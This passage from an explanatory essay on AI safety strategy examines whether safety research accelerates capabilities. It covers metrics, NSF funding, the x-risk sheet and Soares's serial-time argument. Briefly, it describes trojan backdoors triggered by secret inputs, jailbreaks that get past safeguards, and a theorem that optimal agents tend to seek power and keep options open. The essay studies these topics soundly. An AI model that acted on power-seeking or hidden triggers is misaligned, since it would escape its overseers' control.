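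This makes the rule much easier to propose to the ML community, since it accuses nobody and asks most researchers to change nothing. But perfect compliance by safety researchers would not guarantee the outcome that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted, with safe superhuman AI arriving first. The 98 units might still be too fast. (Soares later objected to the weak form for a related reason: work that helps safety more than capabilities can still use up time that other safety research needs.)

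Tomasik had worried that if some people slow down to think while others keep pursuing fast breakthroughs, the cautious are less likely to win the race. The 2022 rule partly avoids this problem because safety researchers can follow it by working on other things, without working more slowly.

### Who adopted the rule?

In February 2023, a government funder, the US National Science Foundation, adopted something close to the rule in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals. The call, made in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $10 million a year for two years. A commenter on the announcement compared the $20 million total with an estimate that the world had spent $10–50 million on AI safety in 2020.

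The call began from the premise that safety requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency and scalability. Applicants had to state precisely what they meant by safety and present a plan for testing whether their system achieved it. Projects with budgets above $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual learning system. The proposals NSF ruled out included those that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

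*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the call after what it describes as a year of negotiation, says this sentence explicitly excludes research with high capability externalities. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the sentence excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On that reading, it might still allow a project that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or one that yields insights more useful for capabilities than for safety.

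The commenter is right about the wording. Suppose a new training method directly reduces a model's overconfidence and also makes it much better at planning. The method passes NSF's test because the safety gain doesn't result from the better planning, but it fails the strict form of the rule. NSF's exclusion serves one of the rule's two purposes, which is to avoid paying for safety improvements that would come anyway as models get better. It does much less for the other purpose, avoiding shorter timelines. NSF required every project description to have four sections, covering the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, but none required applicants to report their method's effect on general capabilities.

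The NSF call also differed from the ML safety agenda by excluding research on securing systems against adversaries, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had included robustness against attackers in the field.

ExecutiveGov, a trade news outlet, reported that the first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Some of them used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest scores in Atari video games as one indicator of general capabilities, so a researcher following their advice would check whether a new reinforcement learning method also raised those scores. The awards show that NSF was willing to fund work on a general learning method when the stated goal was safety, though the choice of technique doesn't show that these projects advanced capabilities.

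The rule was also taught to new researchers. *SERI MATS*, a participant's page of answers from Hendrycks's part of a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, begins with an assignment to summarise the posts on complex systems and capability externalities. Participants could earn bonus points for disagreeing with the posts. The page is evidence that Hendrycks taught the idea, but it provides little evidence of how many of his students later followed it.

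### Where safety research took another course

When Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their paper, some prominent research already used reinforcement learning to fit language models to what users preferred in summaries, answers and computer code. People often described this as teaching a model human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised against it, arguing that users prefer smarter models, so training on such preferences can amount to making a model more generally intelligent. They recommended modelling more lasting values instead, including intrinsic goods such as knowledge and friendship, and the factors that make an action right or wrong.

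Other writers kept the principle of differential development but emphasised speeding up beneficial technologies. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects AI to automate research and so speed up technological progress. Earlier AI systems could then change the world before more powerful ones arrive, so he suggests that boosting beneficial applications of AI may be a high-leverage strategy. This need not conflict with the 2022 rule, which doesn't count skill in a single application as a general capability. But it gives people concerned about AI risk a reason to build useful AI products, whereas the 2022 rule is mainly about which improvements to avoid.

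MIRI also changed course. In 2018 Soares had written that the institute's time was better spent on the core research problems than on outreach, where he thought most of the effort motivated by concern about AI already went. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced a turn towards policy and outreach. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed fast enough at the current pace of AI progress, and that if people couldn't speed it up, they had to slow down capabilities work. The rule for safety researchers had left out that part of Bostrom's principle.

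## How is a method's effect on safety and on capabilities compared?

To check whether a method complies with the rule, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much it changes the safety metric it is supposed to improve and how much it changes scores that usually correlate with general capability. Examples of such scores are accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the reward an agent earns in Atari games.

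Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report both safety and general capability because a safety score alone doesn't show whether a model has also become more capable. In their example, model A has two successors. B improves only on the safety metric, while C also becomes more capable. On a chart with general capability on the horizontal axis and the safety metric on the vertical axis, B is directly above A, and C is above A and to the right. They judge that C doesn't improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that its effect on overall safety is less clear than B's.

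B is easy to judge. C is harder, because a model can move to the right and still gain more safety than its new capability would normally bring. The researcher therefore has to know how much safety normally comes with capability.

### The trend line

Hendrycks and Mazeika work through this comparison for anomaly detection, where a common safety metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more of the unusual inputs but also causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of unusual inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold.

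More simply, AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unusual input a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If two ordinary images score 0.1 and 0.4, and two unusual images score 0.3 and 0.9, the unusual image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the anomaly detection performance of image classifiers against their ImageNet accuracy. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend, which in their words "does not make the model safer than it would be by default". They also find that detection can improve without much gain in accuracy, which puts a model above the trend.

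Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 70%, and that among ordinary models each extra point of accuracy comes with 0.72 points of AUROC. The trend line is then:

Expected AUROC = 70 + 0.72 × (accuracy − 75)

A new training method produces model C, with an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 73.6%. The line predicts 70 + 0.72 × 5 = 73.6 at that accuracy, so C is on the line. Operators will get better warnings, but any other method that made the classifier five points more accurate would have improved them as much. A better detector on the original model produces model B, which has an AUROC of 76% with accuracy still at 75%. The line predicts 70% at that accuracy, so B is 6 points above it.

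The line can also be used to estimate how much of the problem better capabilities would solve without any safety research. At 100% accuracy, it predicts an AUROC of 88%. By this estimate, a model that never misnamed a familiar object would still put an unusual and an ordinary image in the wrong order in 12 of every 100 pairs, and doing better would require work on detection itself. But this is an extrapolation. At 0% accuracy, the same line predicts an AUROC of 16%, far worse than guessing, so it can be right only over the range of models used to fit it.

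### What the two measurements can miss

Real models scatter around a trend line. If ordinary models usually fall within 2 points of the line, a method that scores 6 points above it probably has an effect the trend doesn't explain. If they often fall 5 points from the line, the same result could be luck.

A method's advantage may also disappear as models improve. Suppose the new detector is 6 points above the line at 75% accuracy but only 0.3 points above it at 85%, scoring 77.5% against a predicted 77.2%. The stronger model would score almost as well without the detector. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on flaws that will remain in future models and give less weight to those that scaling will probably fix. For the trend-line test, this means trying the method on models of several sizes.

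Measuring capabilities by accuracy can also miss improvements. If a method halves the cost of training a model without changing its accuracy, the developer can spend the savings on a larger model. A researcher would notice this improvement only by comparing accuracy at equal training cost.

Adding a detector to a fixed model doesn't change the model's weights, so a measurement of its capabilities will show no change. Somebody else might still use the detector to build stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice covers this, since they want researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities". They mention that anomaly detection could be used in active learning, where a system picks the examples it is most uncertain about for people to label first. A researcher could test this by having people label 10,000 examples chosen by the detector and 10,000 chosen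 at random, then training a model on each set and comparing their accuracy.

### Should the comparison be a ratio?

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers improve a safety–capabilities ratio. They qualify the phrase with "so to speak" and give no formula for the ratio, and it is better read as a figure of speech.

One literal reading is to divide a model's safety score by its capability score. Model A has a ratio of 70/75, or about 0.93, and model C has 73.6/80, or 0.92, so the new training method makes the ratio slightly worse. But guessing already gives an AUROC of 50%, so it would be just as reasonable to count only the points above 50. Model A then has 20/75, or about 0.27, and model C has 23.6/80, or about 0.30, so the same method improves the ratio. The results differ only because the two calculations use different zero points for the safety score.

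Dividing the gain in safety by the gain in capability makes more sense, because gains don't depend on where the scale starts. The ratio still depends on the size of the units, and it breaks down when the capability gain is close to zero, as the strict form of the rule requires for safety research. A project that gains 6 points of safety and 0.1 points of capability has a ratio of 60, while one that gains 1 point of safety and 0.01 points of capability has a ratio of 100. A funder who ranked projects by this ratio would choose the second, giving up 5 points of safety to avoid 0.09 points of capability. If capability is measured as accuracy on a test with 10,000 images, 0.1 points is ten images and 0.01 points is one image, so random noise could easily reverse the ranking.

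The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is undefined when a method leaves capabilities unchanged, and misleading when it reduces them. A method that raises safety by 4 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points has a ratio of −2, and so does a method that lowers safety by 4 points and raises accuracy by 2 points.

Subtracting the capability gain from the safety gain avoids these problems, but it treats a point on one metric as worth a point on the other. Suppose the trend were steeper, so that AUROC rose 1.5 points for each point of accuracy. A method that moved a model along this trend and raised accuracy by 5 points would raise AUROC by 7.5, and the difference of 2.5 points would look like an improvement in the balance.

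The distance from the trend fixes this by using existing models to set how much a capability gain counts against a safety gain. For a model that starts on the line, the distance is the safety gain minus the slope times the capability gain. The table compares the measures for some invented projects, using the earlier slope of 0.72.

| Project | Capability gain | Safety gain | Ratio | Difference | Distance from trend |
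|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-trained model (C) | 5 | 3.6 | 0.72 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Detector on the fixed model (B) | 0 | 6 | undefined | 6 | 6 |
| Large safety gain, slight capability gain | 0.1 | 6 | 60 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Small safety gain, tiny capability gain | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Powerful general training method | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Classifier made worse, detection unchanged | −20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 14.4 |

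The distance is the best of these measures, but the last two rows show why nobody should use it alone. The powerful general method beats the detector on distance, yet it also adds 10 points of accuracy, which is exactly the kind of gain that people worry will shorten timelines. Making the classifier worse gives the largest distance by a wide margin, even though the detector is no better than before. The distance tests whether a method improves safety more than it would have improved by default, but not whether the method brings dangerous AI nearer or whether anyone would want to use the result.

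So a paper should report both raw gains alongside the distance. Someone who follows the weak form of the rule can look mainly at the distance, as long as the safety gain is positive, but the strict form depends on the capability gain.

None of these measures lets us compare progress on different safety goals, because 6 points of AUROC and 6 points of resistance to attack measure different things. Points on the same scale aren't equally valuable either. Raising AUROC from 70% to 76% cuts the wrongly ordered pairs from 30 in a hundred to 24, while raising it from 93% to 99% cuts them from 7 to 1. Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale that reflects this, called nines of reliability. A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The first improvement is about 0.10 nines and the second about 0.85. They favour this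 scale for existential risks because even one failure would be unacceptable, so greater reliability is always worthwhile. A researcher who switched from points to nines could rank the same projects differently.

### The x-risk sheet

Some effects of research don't show up in any score. Hendrycks and Mazeika cover these in their x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for authors. Six of its 15 questions, numbers 9 to 14, concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in words, and for questions 11 to 14 they tick a box if the answer is yes.

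| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 9. How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Authors make their case, most simply by arguing that safety improves and that there is no appreciable capability externality |
| 10. How might the work hasten general capabilities or x-risks? | Authors have to argue against themselves |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that usually belong to capabilities research? | A yes is evidence of an externality, though not decisive |
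| 12. Does it improve, or help research towards, general abilities such as prediction, planning or efficiency? | A yes weakens the case that the work improves the balance |
| 13. Does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in people? | People are the existing example of general intelligence, so a skill that follows human aptitude may follow machine capability too |
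| 14. Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities or the study of AI? | A yes suggests that the externality is relatively high |

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five published papers. One of them, *Neural Cleanse*, is about trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a secret trigger appears in its input. The method searches for patterns that could be the trigger, and developers can use what it finds to train the behaviour out of the model. Under question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that this search is very specific to trojans and unlikely to help with general capabilities. Under question 10, they suggest that reliable trojan detection could lead militaries to trust AI more and so increase the risk of AI weapons. They add at the end of the sheet that militaries would have strong incentives to build such weapons anyway, and that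 the tools also reduce the risk of someone maliciously steering another person's AI. They left the boxes for questions 11 to 14 blank.

Another example is the theoretical paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of decision-making, optimal agents tend to acquire power and keep their options open. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer question 9 by saying that the work strengthens the case for taking power-seeking seriously and has no capability externalities. They leave the same four boxes blank and answer question 10 with only "N/A".

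That answer may be right, since nobody can run a proof as an agent. But question 10 exists to make authors look for a weakness, and a sceptical colleague might have pointed out, for example, that a developer of planning agents could take the theorem as a hint that keeping options open is a good general strategy. The effect would be very small, but most of the effects that the question is meant to catch are also very small.

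The sheet for *Jiminy Cricket* shows how much the answers depend on who fills it in. *Jiminy Cricket* introduced 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of each action, so that researchers can measure whether an agent behaves well. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a software library so that the language model GPT-2 would generate text more efficiently. The answer to question 10 is that this contributes to general capabilities research, yet the box for question 12 is blank, although efficiency is on that question's list. The explanation given is that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups. This is reasonable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had both worked on the paper, and most authors could make a similar argument about their own side effects. To their credit, they ticked question 13 for *Outlier Exposure*,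 an anomaly detection paper they had also written with a colleague.

None of the sheet's questions requires a number. An author could answer question 9 with the two measurements, but a paragraph of argument is enough, as it was for trojans and power-seeking. The sheet also has no total score, and according to its instructions, single answers don't decide whether work reduces existential risk. The sheet is therefore a weak test of whether a method satisfies the rule. It is more useful as a list of things to think about, and published answers give reviewers something specific to dispute.

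### Which research areas pass?

The same reasoning can be applied to whole areas of research. Adversarial robustness satisfies the rule against advancing capabilities because adversarial training lowers accuracy. In their sheet for the best-known method, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that adversarial training has improved the overall performance of some language models, but they regard this as a one-off with little potential for further gains. Calibration also satisfies the rule, because a model's confidence estimates can become more accurate without the model gaining any knowledge.

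Research on truthfulness breaks the rule against advancing capabilities if it pursues truthfulness through accuracy. Learning people's preferences over general tasks also breaks the rule, because people prefer smarter models. This objection applies to much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies later used in their chatbots.

Hendrycks applies the test to several other areas in his review of the field. Work on making models averse to power most clearly does well, since it restricts a model's options and would by default make it less capable. Honesty research also does well, but a lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has and doesn't show, which a developer could use to get more advanced behaviour from it. He suggests that researchers may avoid this by studying the model's concept of truth instead of querying what it knows.

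Other areas are acceptable only if researchers restrict how they work on them. Hendrycks accepts AI systems that help with moral philosophy if their builders apply existing capabilities to moral questions, but he expects extremely high externalities from systems that are superhuman at research in general. A model that judges actions by their consequences has to predict those consequences, and he wants researchers to use the predictive ability that models already have. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more tentative about using ML to improve political leaders' decisions, for instance by forecasting geopolitical events. They would consider this area less promising if its externalities proved hard to avoid.

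Most of this sorting rests on argument, since Hendrycks and Mazeika plot measurements only for anomaly detection. An area can also contain very different projects. In preference learning, for example, the people who rate a model's answers could be told to reward it for admitting uncertainty or for refusing to help with a weapon, and neither requires a smarter model. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly allow for this, since they write that the externalities depend on which preferences a researcher models. The sorting is best treated as predictions about which areas would show an externality if measured.

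### Comparing models instead of methods

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues checked some of these predictions against data. They scored chat models' capability along the main dimension on which the models differed, then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety test. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated with capability at 81.2%, and MT-Bench, which rates conversations in line with human preferences, at 78.7%. Both results fit the earlier judgements about truthfulness and preference learning. Results for robustness and morality were mixed. ANLI, an older language test made of examples that had fooled earlier models, correlated at 81.5%, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts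 designed to get past a model's safeguards, correlated at between −28% and −43%. Recognising everyday moral considerations correlated at 82.2%, while avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games correlated at −49.9%. About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely, and the researchers concluded that it is difficult to predict which ones will.

These figures compare different models, so they don't measure how a method changes any one model. Calibration is the clearest example. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Across chat models, better Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with higher accuracy, which makes the score look like a poor guide to safety.

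A model that always claims to be 95% sure and is right 75% of the time scores about 0.228 on a simplified Brier score that looks only at the chosen answer. Calibration error contributes (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04, and the remaining uncertainty contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If a researcher gets the model to claim 75% instead, the calibration error disappears and the score improves to about 0.188. The whole improvement comes from calibration, because the model gives the same answers. A stronger model that claims 99% and is right 90% of the time scores about 0.098, mostly because it is more accurate. The Brier score therefore tracks accuracy when people compare different models, but measures the change in calibration when a researcher recalibrates one model. A low correlation between a safety metric and capabilities doesn't show that a method leaves capabilities unchanged either, since a new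 training technique could improve calibration and also make the model much better at mathematics.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration on a single model, but they don't trust the research community to keep the model fixed. When a safety test becomes popular, researchers are under strong pressure to raise scores in whatever way is easiest. Early research on images corrupted by things like blur used metrics that controlled for capability, and later work gradually stopped using them, although keeping the model fixed is still common in anomaly detection. Ren and colleagues prefer tests that don't reward greater accuracy. For calibration they recommend a metric that leaves out the second term of the sum above, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1% across chat models. This is good advice for someone designing a test on which many groups will compete.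 To find out whether one method follows the rule, a researcher still has to apply it to a particular model, at a fixed training cost, and measure what changes.

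## Can research that helps safety more than capabilities still raise the risk?

It can, because a capability gain may bring powerful AI closer, leaving less time for all other safety research. A project can improve the balance between safety and capabilities, as the weak form of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule asks, and still set the field back more than it helps. Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's policy of keeping results private, made this case in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He kept hearing researchers say that their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities, but he thought most such work did more harm than good.

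His argument is about serial time, the calendar time that research needs because its steps must be done in order, no matter how many people work on it.

### Soares's toy model

Suppose that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares also gives a more realistic way to reach 900, in which 1,800 people work for ten years and 10% of them do the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four strands of 25 consecutive years. Four people can work on these in parallel, but no strand can be finished in less than 25 years.

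If powerful AI is 26 years off, researchers who start now will finish the strands with a year to spare. But if a project delivers all 900 parallel years of research and also brings powerful AI forward by two years, the AI arrives in year 24, when each strand is still a year short. Alignment then fails with 996 of the 1,000 person-years done, and Soares calls the lost two years "a death sentence".

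One reader objected that the four strands also run in parallel, and that the five-year pieces still take at least five years. The reader is right, so the distinction between serial and parallel research is one of degree. The conclusion still holds, because it depends on the longest minimum time that any necessary piece of research takes.

The choice of 26 years matters more. If powerful AI were 40 years off, losing two years would leave the strands 13 years to spare. If it were 20 years off, the strands would fail with or without the project. Losing two years changes the outcome only when the arrival date is close to the time needed, and nobody knows the arrival date. Suppose instead that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. The chance that the strands get their 25 years is then 15/30, or 50%. If a project brings the whole range forward by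 two years, the chance drops to 13/30, or about 43%. A project that brings it forward by one week lowers the chance by about 0.06 percentage points. On this assumption, a small acceleration adds a small risk, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

Soares thought powerful AI would more likely than not arrive before "decades" had passed. By his estimate, then, a strand of research that needs 25 years would probably run out of time whatever safety researchers did. Their restraint matters in the less likely case where there is nearly enough time, and he says he expects more time when he assumes that things go well.

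### When does a project break even?

In the simpler case, all safety research can be done in parallel and one researcher-year is as good as another. Let T be the number of years until powerful AI arrives and r the number of researcher-years of safety progress the field makes each year. A project adds g researcher-years of safety progress and brings the arrival forward by d years.

- Without the project, the field makes r × T researcher-years of progress before powerful AI arrives.
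- With it, the field makes r × (T − d) + g.

The second total is larger only if

g > r × d

Suppose a field makes 600 researcher-years of progress a year and a project adds 30. If the project brings powerful AI forward by a week, the field loses about 11.5 researcher-years (600/52), so the project still helps. If it brings powerful AI forward by a month, the field loses 50, so the project does harm. The break-even point is 30/600 of a year, or about 18 days.

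The loss falls on the whole field, including people who get nothing from the project. A commenter on Soares's note made this point about training on human feedback and about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Both are central to some alignment programmes, but if they advance capabilities, they leave researchers in other programmes with less time. A team that counts only its own lost time will therefore underestimate r.

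The rate r should also be the field's rate in the period that disappears, which is the last stretch before powerful AI arrives. If the field has doubled by then, a lost week costs 23 researcher-years instead of 11.5. (Whether a year near the end is worth more than a year now, even with the same number of researchers, is a separate dispute.)

The value of g also needs correcting because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many people make less than twice as much progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological progress across the whole economy and assumes that its pace rises with research effort to the power of 3/4, so doubling the effort multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The exponent is a modelling choice, since estimates for the whole economy are hard to make. If it held for safety research, an extra researcher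 would add only three quarters as much as the average one. Thirty extra years of labour would then produce as much progress as 22.5 average years, and the break-even point would fall from 18 days to about 14.

### What is wrong with "two for one"

Soares had heard people defend their work by saying it produced two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. This ratio alone doesn't show whether the work reduces risk, because amounts of safety research and capabilities research can't be compared until someone converts the capability gain into lost time.

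Suppose a project yields 30 researcher-years of safety progress and 15 of capabilities progress, and the safety field as a whole makes 600 researcher-years of progress a year. If 12,000 researchers are advancing capabilities and their work is perfectly parallel, the project brings powerful AI forward by about 11 hours, and the safety field loses 0.75 researcher-years. The project is clearly worth it, and so is any project with a ratio of safety to capabilities progress better than 1 to 20. If only 200 researchers are advancing capabilities, the same project brings powerful AI forward by 27 days, and the safety field loses 45 researcher-years, which is more than the 30 the project yields. A project would then need a ratio better than 3 to 1 to be worth it.

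The weak form of the rule can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the relative sizes of the two fields. When the capabilities field is much larger, the break-even condition is easy to meet, and Soares's objection has to depend on the strands of safety research that must be done in sequence.

### Time that extra researchers cannot replace

If some necessary strand of research needs L more consecutive years, there is a second condition:

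T − d ≥ L

The project's contribution g doesn't appear in it. No amount of parallel research from a project can make up for powerful AI arriving before the strand is finished.

This second condition can also fail when many projects that each look fine are combined. Suppose 100 projects like the one above each add 30 researcher-years and bring powerful AI forward by a week. Each passes the break-even test. Together they add 3,000 researcher-years, more than three times all the parallel work in Soares's model. But if their effects on the arrival date add up, they also bring powerful AI forward by nearly two years, and the 25-year strands fail.

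Progress on the strand itself can make up for lost time. If a project shortens the strand by m years, the condition becomes T − d ≥ L − m, so the project leaves the strand better off whenever m is larger than d. A commenter on Soares's note gave an example in which m is smaller. Alignment has three parts that must be done in sequence, each taking at least five years, and powerful AI is 16 years away. A project cuts the current part from eight years to seven but also brings powerful AI two years closer, leaving 14. Before the project, the three parts needed at least 18 years, two more than were available. Afterwards they need at least 17, so the shortfall grows to three years. Further speedups could have closed the first gap but can't close the second, because the three parts can never take less than 15 years in total.

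Soares's own exception follows the same logic. He felt much more positive about some theoretical research on agent foundations, roughly the study of what goal-directed minds are and how they reason, even where it might also advance capabilities. He thought its alignment progress was much more serial than most, and that ML researchers, whose attention is elsewhere, would be less likely to rush to use a leaked insight. He still wanted agent foundations researchers to avoid publishing large advances that were especially likely to shorten timelines. If unusual research shortens timelines at all, he added, it is more likely to shorten them by a lot, because nobody else is about to have the same idea.

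His argument therefore replaces both forms of the rule, including the strict one, with a comparison in units of time. The exception also favours the kind of research his own institute was known for, which is a reason to want outside evidence about which research is serial.

### Which safety research is serial?

Soares thinks the most parallel work is observational. If people had an AI whose thinking they could partly read, many researchers could study it at once, each looking at a different behaviour. The most serial work, in his view, is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. He thinks much current alignment research falls somewhere between the two.

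His evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody going away for years to rework the basic ideas. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation, trained on those concepts but less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

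These cases show that conceptual work has often been slow, but not how slow it has to be, since nobody tried to speed up Grothendieck's work by giving him a thousand well-funded colleagues. A commenter pointed out that the cases also all come from theory, whereas engineering is much easier to do in parallel, and technological progress has sped up in wartime. Another commenter answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because people have to work out how to do it even in principle before they can put large numbers of engineers to work on it. The two commenters disagree about the size of L, which doesn't change the conditions. If the remaining conceptual work takes three years instead of 25, the second condition will rarely matter and the break-even test will decide most cases.

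More generally, we should expect some serial steps in any research. The economist Phil Trammell, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. But with an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could run tests side by side that they would otherwise run in sequence. Better tools may also let safety researchers do some serial work in parallel. If so, L isn't fixed, and a project that looks like ordinary parallel work could shorten a strand by giving other researchers such tools.

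It is also hard to know in advance which work is serial. One commenter on Soares's note argued that much work that turned out to be a serial bottleneck had looked parallel beforehand. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a possible case. Soares's picture of an army of observers suggests that it is parallel, but another commenter suggested that parts of it are serial, such as first working out how to interpret transformers (the design behind most language models). If so, having a more capable model to study might shorten the serial work by more than it shortens the time available. Trammell considers how far research can be parallelised an important, barely studied question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

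This uncertainty about the values of g, m and L weakens Soares's advice in practice. It is also a reason not to neglect the parallel research. Both kinds of research have to be finished, so if institutions never assign enough people to the 900 years of parallel work, alignment fails even if the four strands are complete.

### Does building powerful AI have serial steps too?

Soares's model divides alignment work into serial and parallel parts but doesn't divide the work of building the AI in the same way. A commenter on his note asked what would happen if it did. Suppose one strand of capabilities research will take 26 years and all the other capabilities work will be finished by year 20. A safety project that helps finish the other work in year 19 does advance capabilities, and a test of general capabilities might well detect the gain. But powerful AI still arrives in year 26, because only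 progress on the 26-year strand can change that date.

AI development clearly has some serial steps. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or other technical advances. The commenter guessed, though, that Soares would expect few serial research steps to remain before powerful AI, because people may be able to build it with roughly current methods.

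Another commenter thought that almost all capabilities work that affects timelines is scaling, meaning building larger models with more computing power, and doubted that research on prompts or interpretability would make much difference. On reflection, the commenter also included work that makes AI systems more goal-directed, which they considered both very dangerous for timelines and necessary for aligning any AI.

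These replies are about the value of d. They leave the arithmetic unchanged but could reverse the result for many projects. If d is zero, any project that adds to safety passes, however large its measured capability gain. A researcher who accepts this reply needs some idea of what is holding back powerful AI, which test scores alone won't provide.

### A workable craft of alignment

One reply under the note does change the calculation in Soares's model, where researchers either finish the whole job before powerful AI arrives or fail. The commenter found this persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. Perhaps people can get by with a craft, meaning a set of methods that work on models up to a certain level of capability without a full theory behind them. They would then have to improve the craft before each more capable generation of models.

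Suppose that existing safety methods work on models up to capability level 50 and that the strongest model is at level 45. The methods improve by 8 levels a year and the models by 10, so the models overtake the methods after two and a half years. Now suppose that a project raises the methods to level 54 and the models to level 47. If the yearly rates stay the same, the models overtake the methods after three and a half years. The project brings every later level of capability forward by about ten weeks, so a field with r = 600 would lose about 120 researcher-years, but it also delays the point at which the models overtake the methods by a year.

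In this setting, the weak form of the rule is close to the right test because safety gains and capability gains are both measured in levels of model capability. The lead of safety methods over models grows whenever the methods gain more levels than the models do.

But a bigger lead only postpones the problem if models keep improving faster than the methods. The commenter hoped that aligned AI systems would help develop the methods for their successors, but thought that in practice developers would probably have to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align. The approach also requires capability to rise gradually. If models jumped from level 45 to level 90 in one step, a lead of seven levels would be no better than a lead of five. The commenter expected at least a few years between an AI as intelligent as a village idiot and one that matches the mathematician John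 von Neumann, and longer before AI is strongly superhuman. Soares expected a handful of years at best after the first rudimentary general AI.

The two sides largely agree on how good alignment has to be. Responding to a related objection, a defender of Soares's view said that perfect or provable alignment was never the goal, and that a powerful AI with a fair chance of leaving survivors would count as success. The two sides disagree about whether a craft can achieve even that, or will stop working at the level where failure is fatal.

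Another commenter asked Soares for numbers, writing that nearly everything people do affects timelines and that other effects are often larger, such as a project's influence on the attitudes of the people who will develop powerful AI. Counting such an effect would add a term to the project's side of the break-even condition. Soares's note has no estimate of g, r or d for any actual project, and d is the hardest of the three to guess. A project with g = 30 meets the condition if it brings powerful AI forward by a week, but not if it does so by a month.

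## How much can one safety researcher speed up the whole field?

An average safety researcher probably speeds up AI progress by only minutes a year, though a rare important idea could speed it up by much more. Whether those minutes matter depends on how much the same researcher advances safety.

A dispute about the size of this effect began with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. The post argued against two reasons people in the field gave for tolerating capability gains. One was that the gains do little harm if somebody else would soon make them anyway. As an example, the post cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. He had written that safety research probably accounts for only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed it up, and work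 in a field where each extra person adds less than the last.

### The three-factor estimate

A long comment under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, apparently by Christiano himself, put numbers on this. It multiplies three guesses:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The comment uses 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
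- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is how many months of safety research it takes to make up for capabilities arriving one month sooner. The guess is 10.

Harm as a share of benefit = A × B × C

In one month, the safety field makes a month of safety progress. If A is 1% and B is 10%, it also advances capabilities by a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes. Multiplying by 10 gives a loss of about seven hours of safety research, or 1% of the month's benefit. If A is 10% instead, the loss is 10% of the benefit.

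C is more than 1 because people also lose other kinds of preparation when powerful AI arrives sooner. Governments, for example, have a month less to write and enforce rules. In the break-even condition g > r × d, r then includes everyone's preparation. The commenter thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little useful preparation to lose, and expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI.

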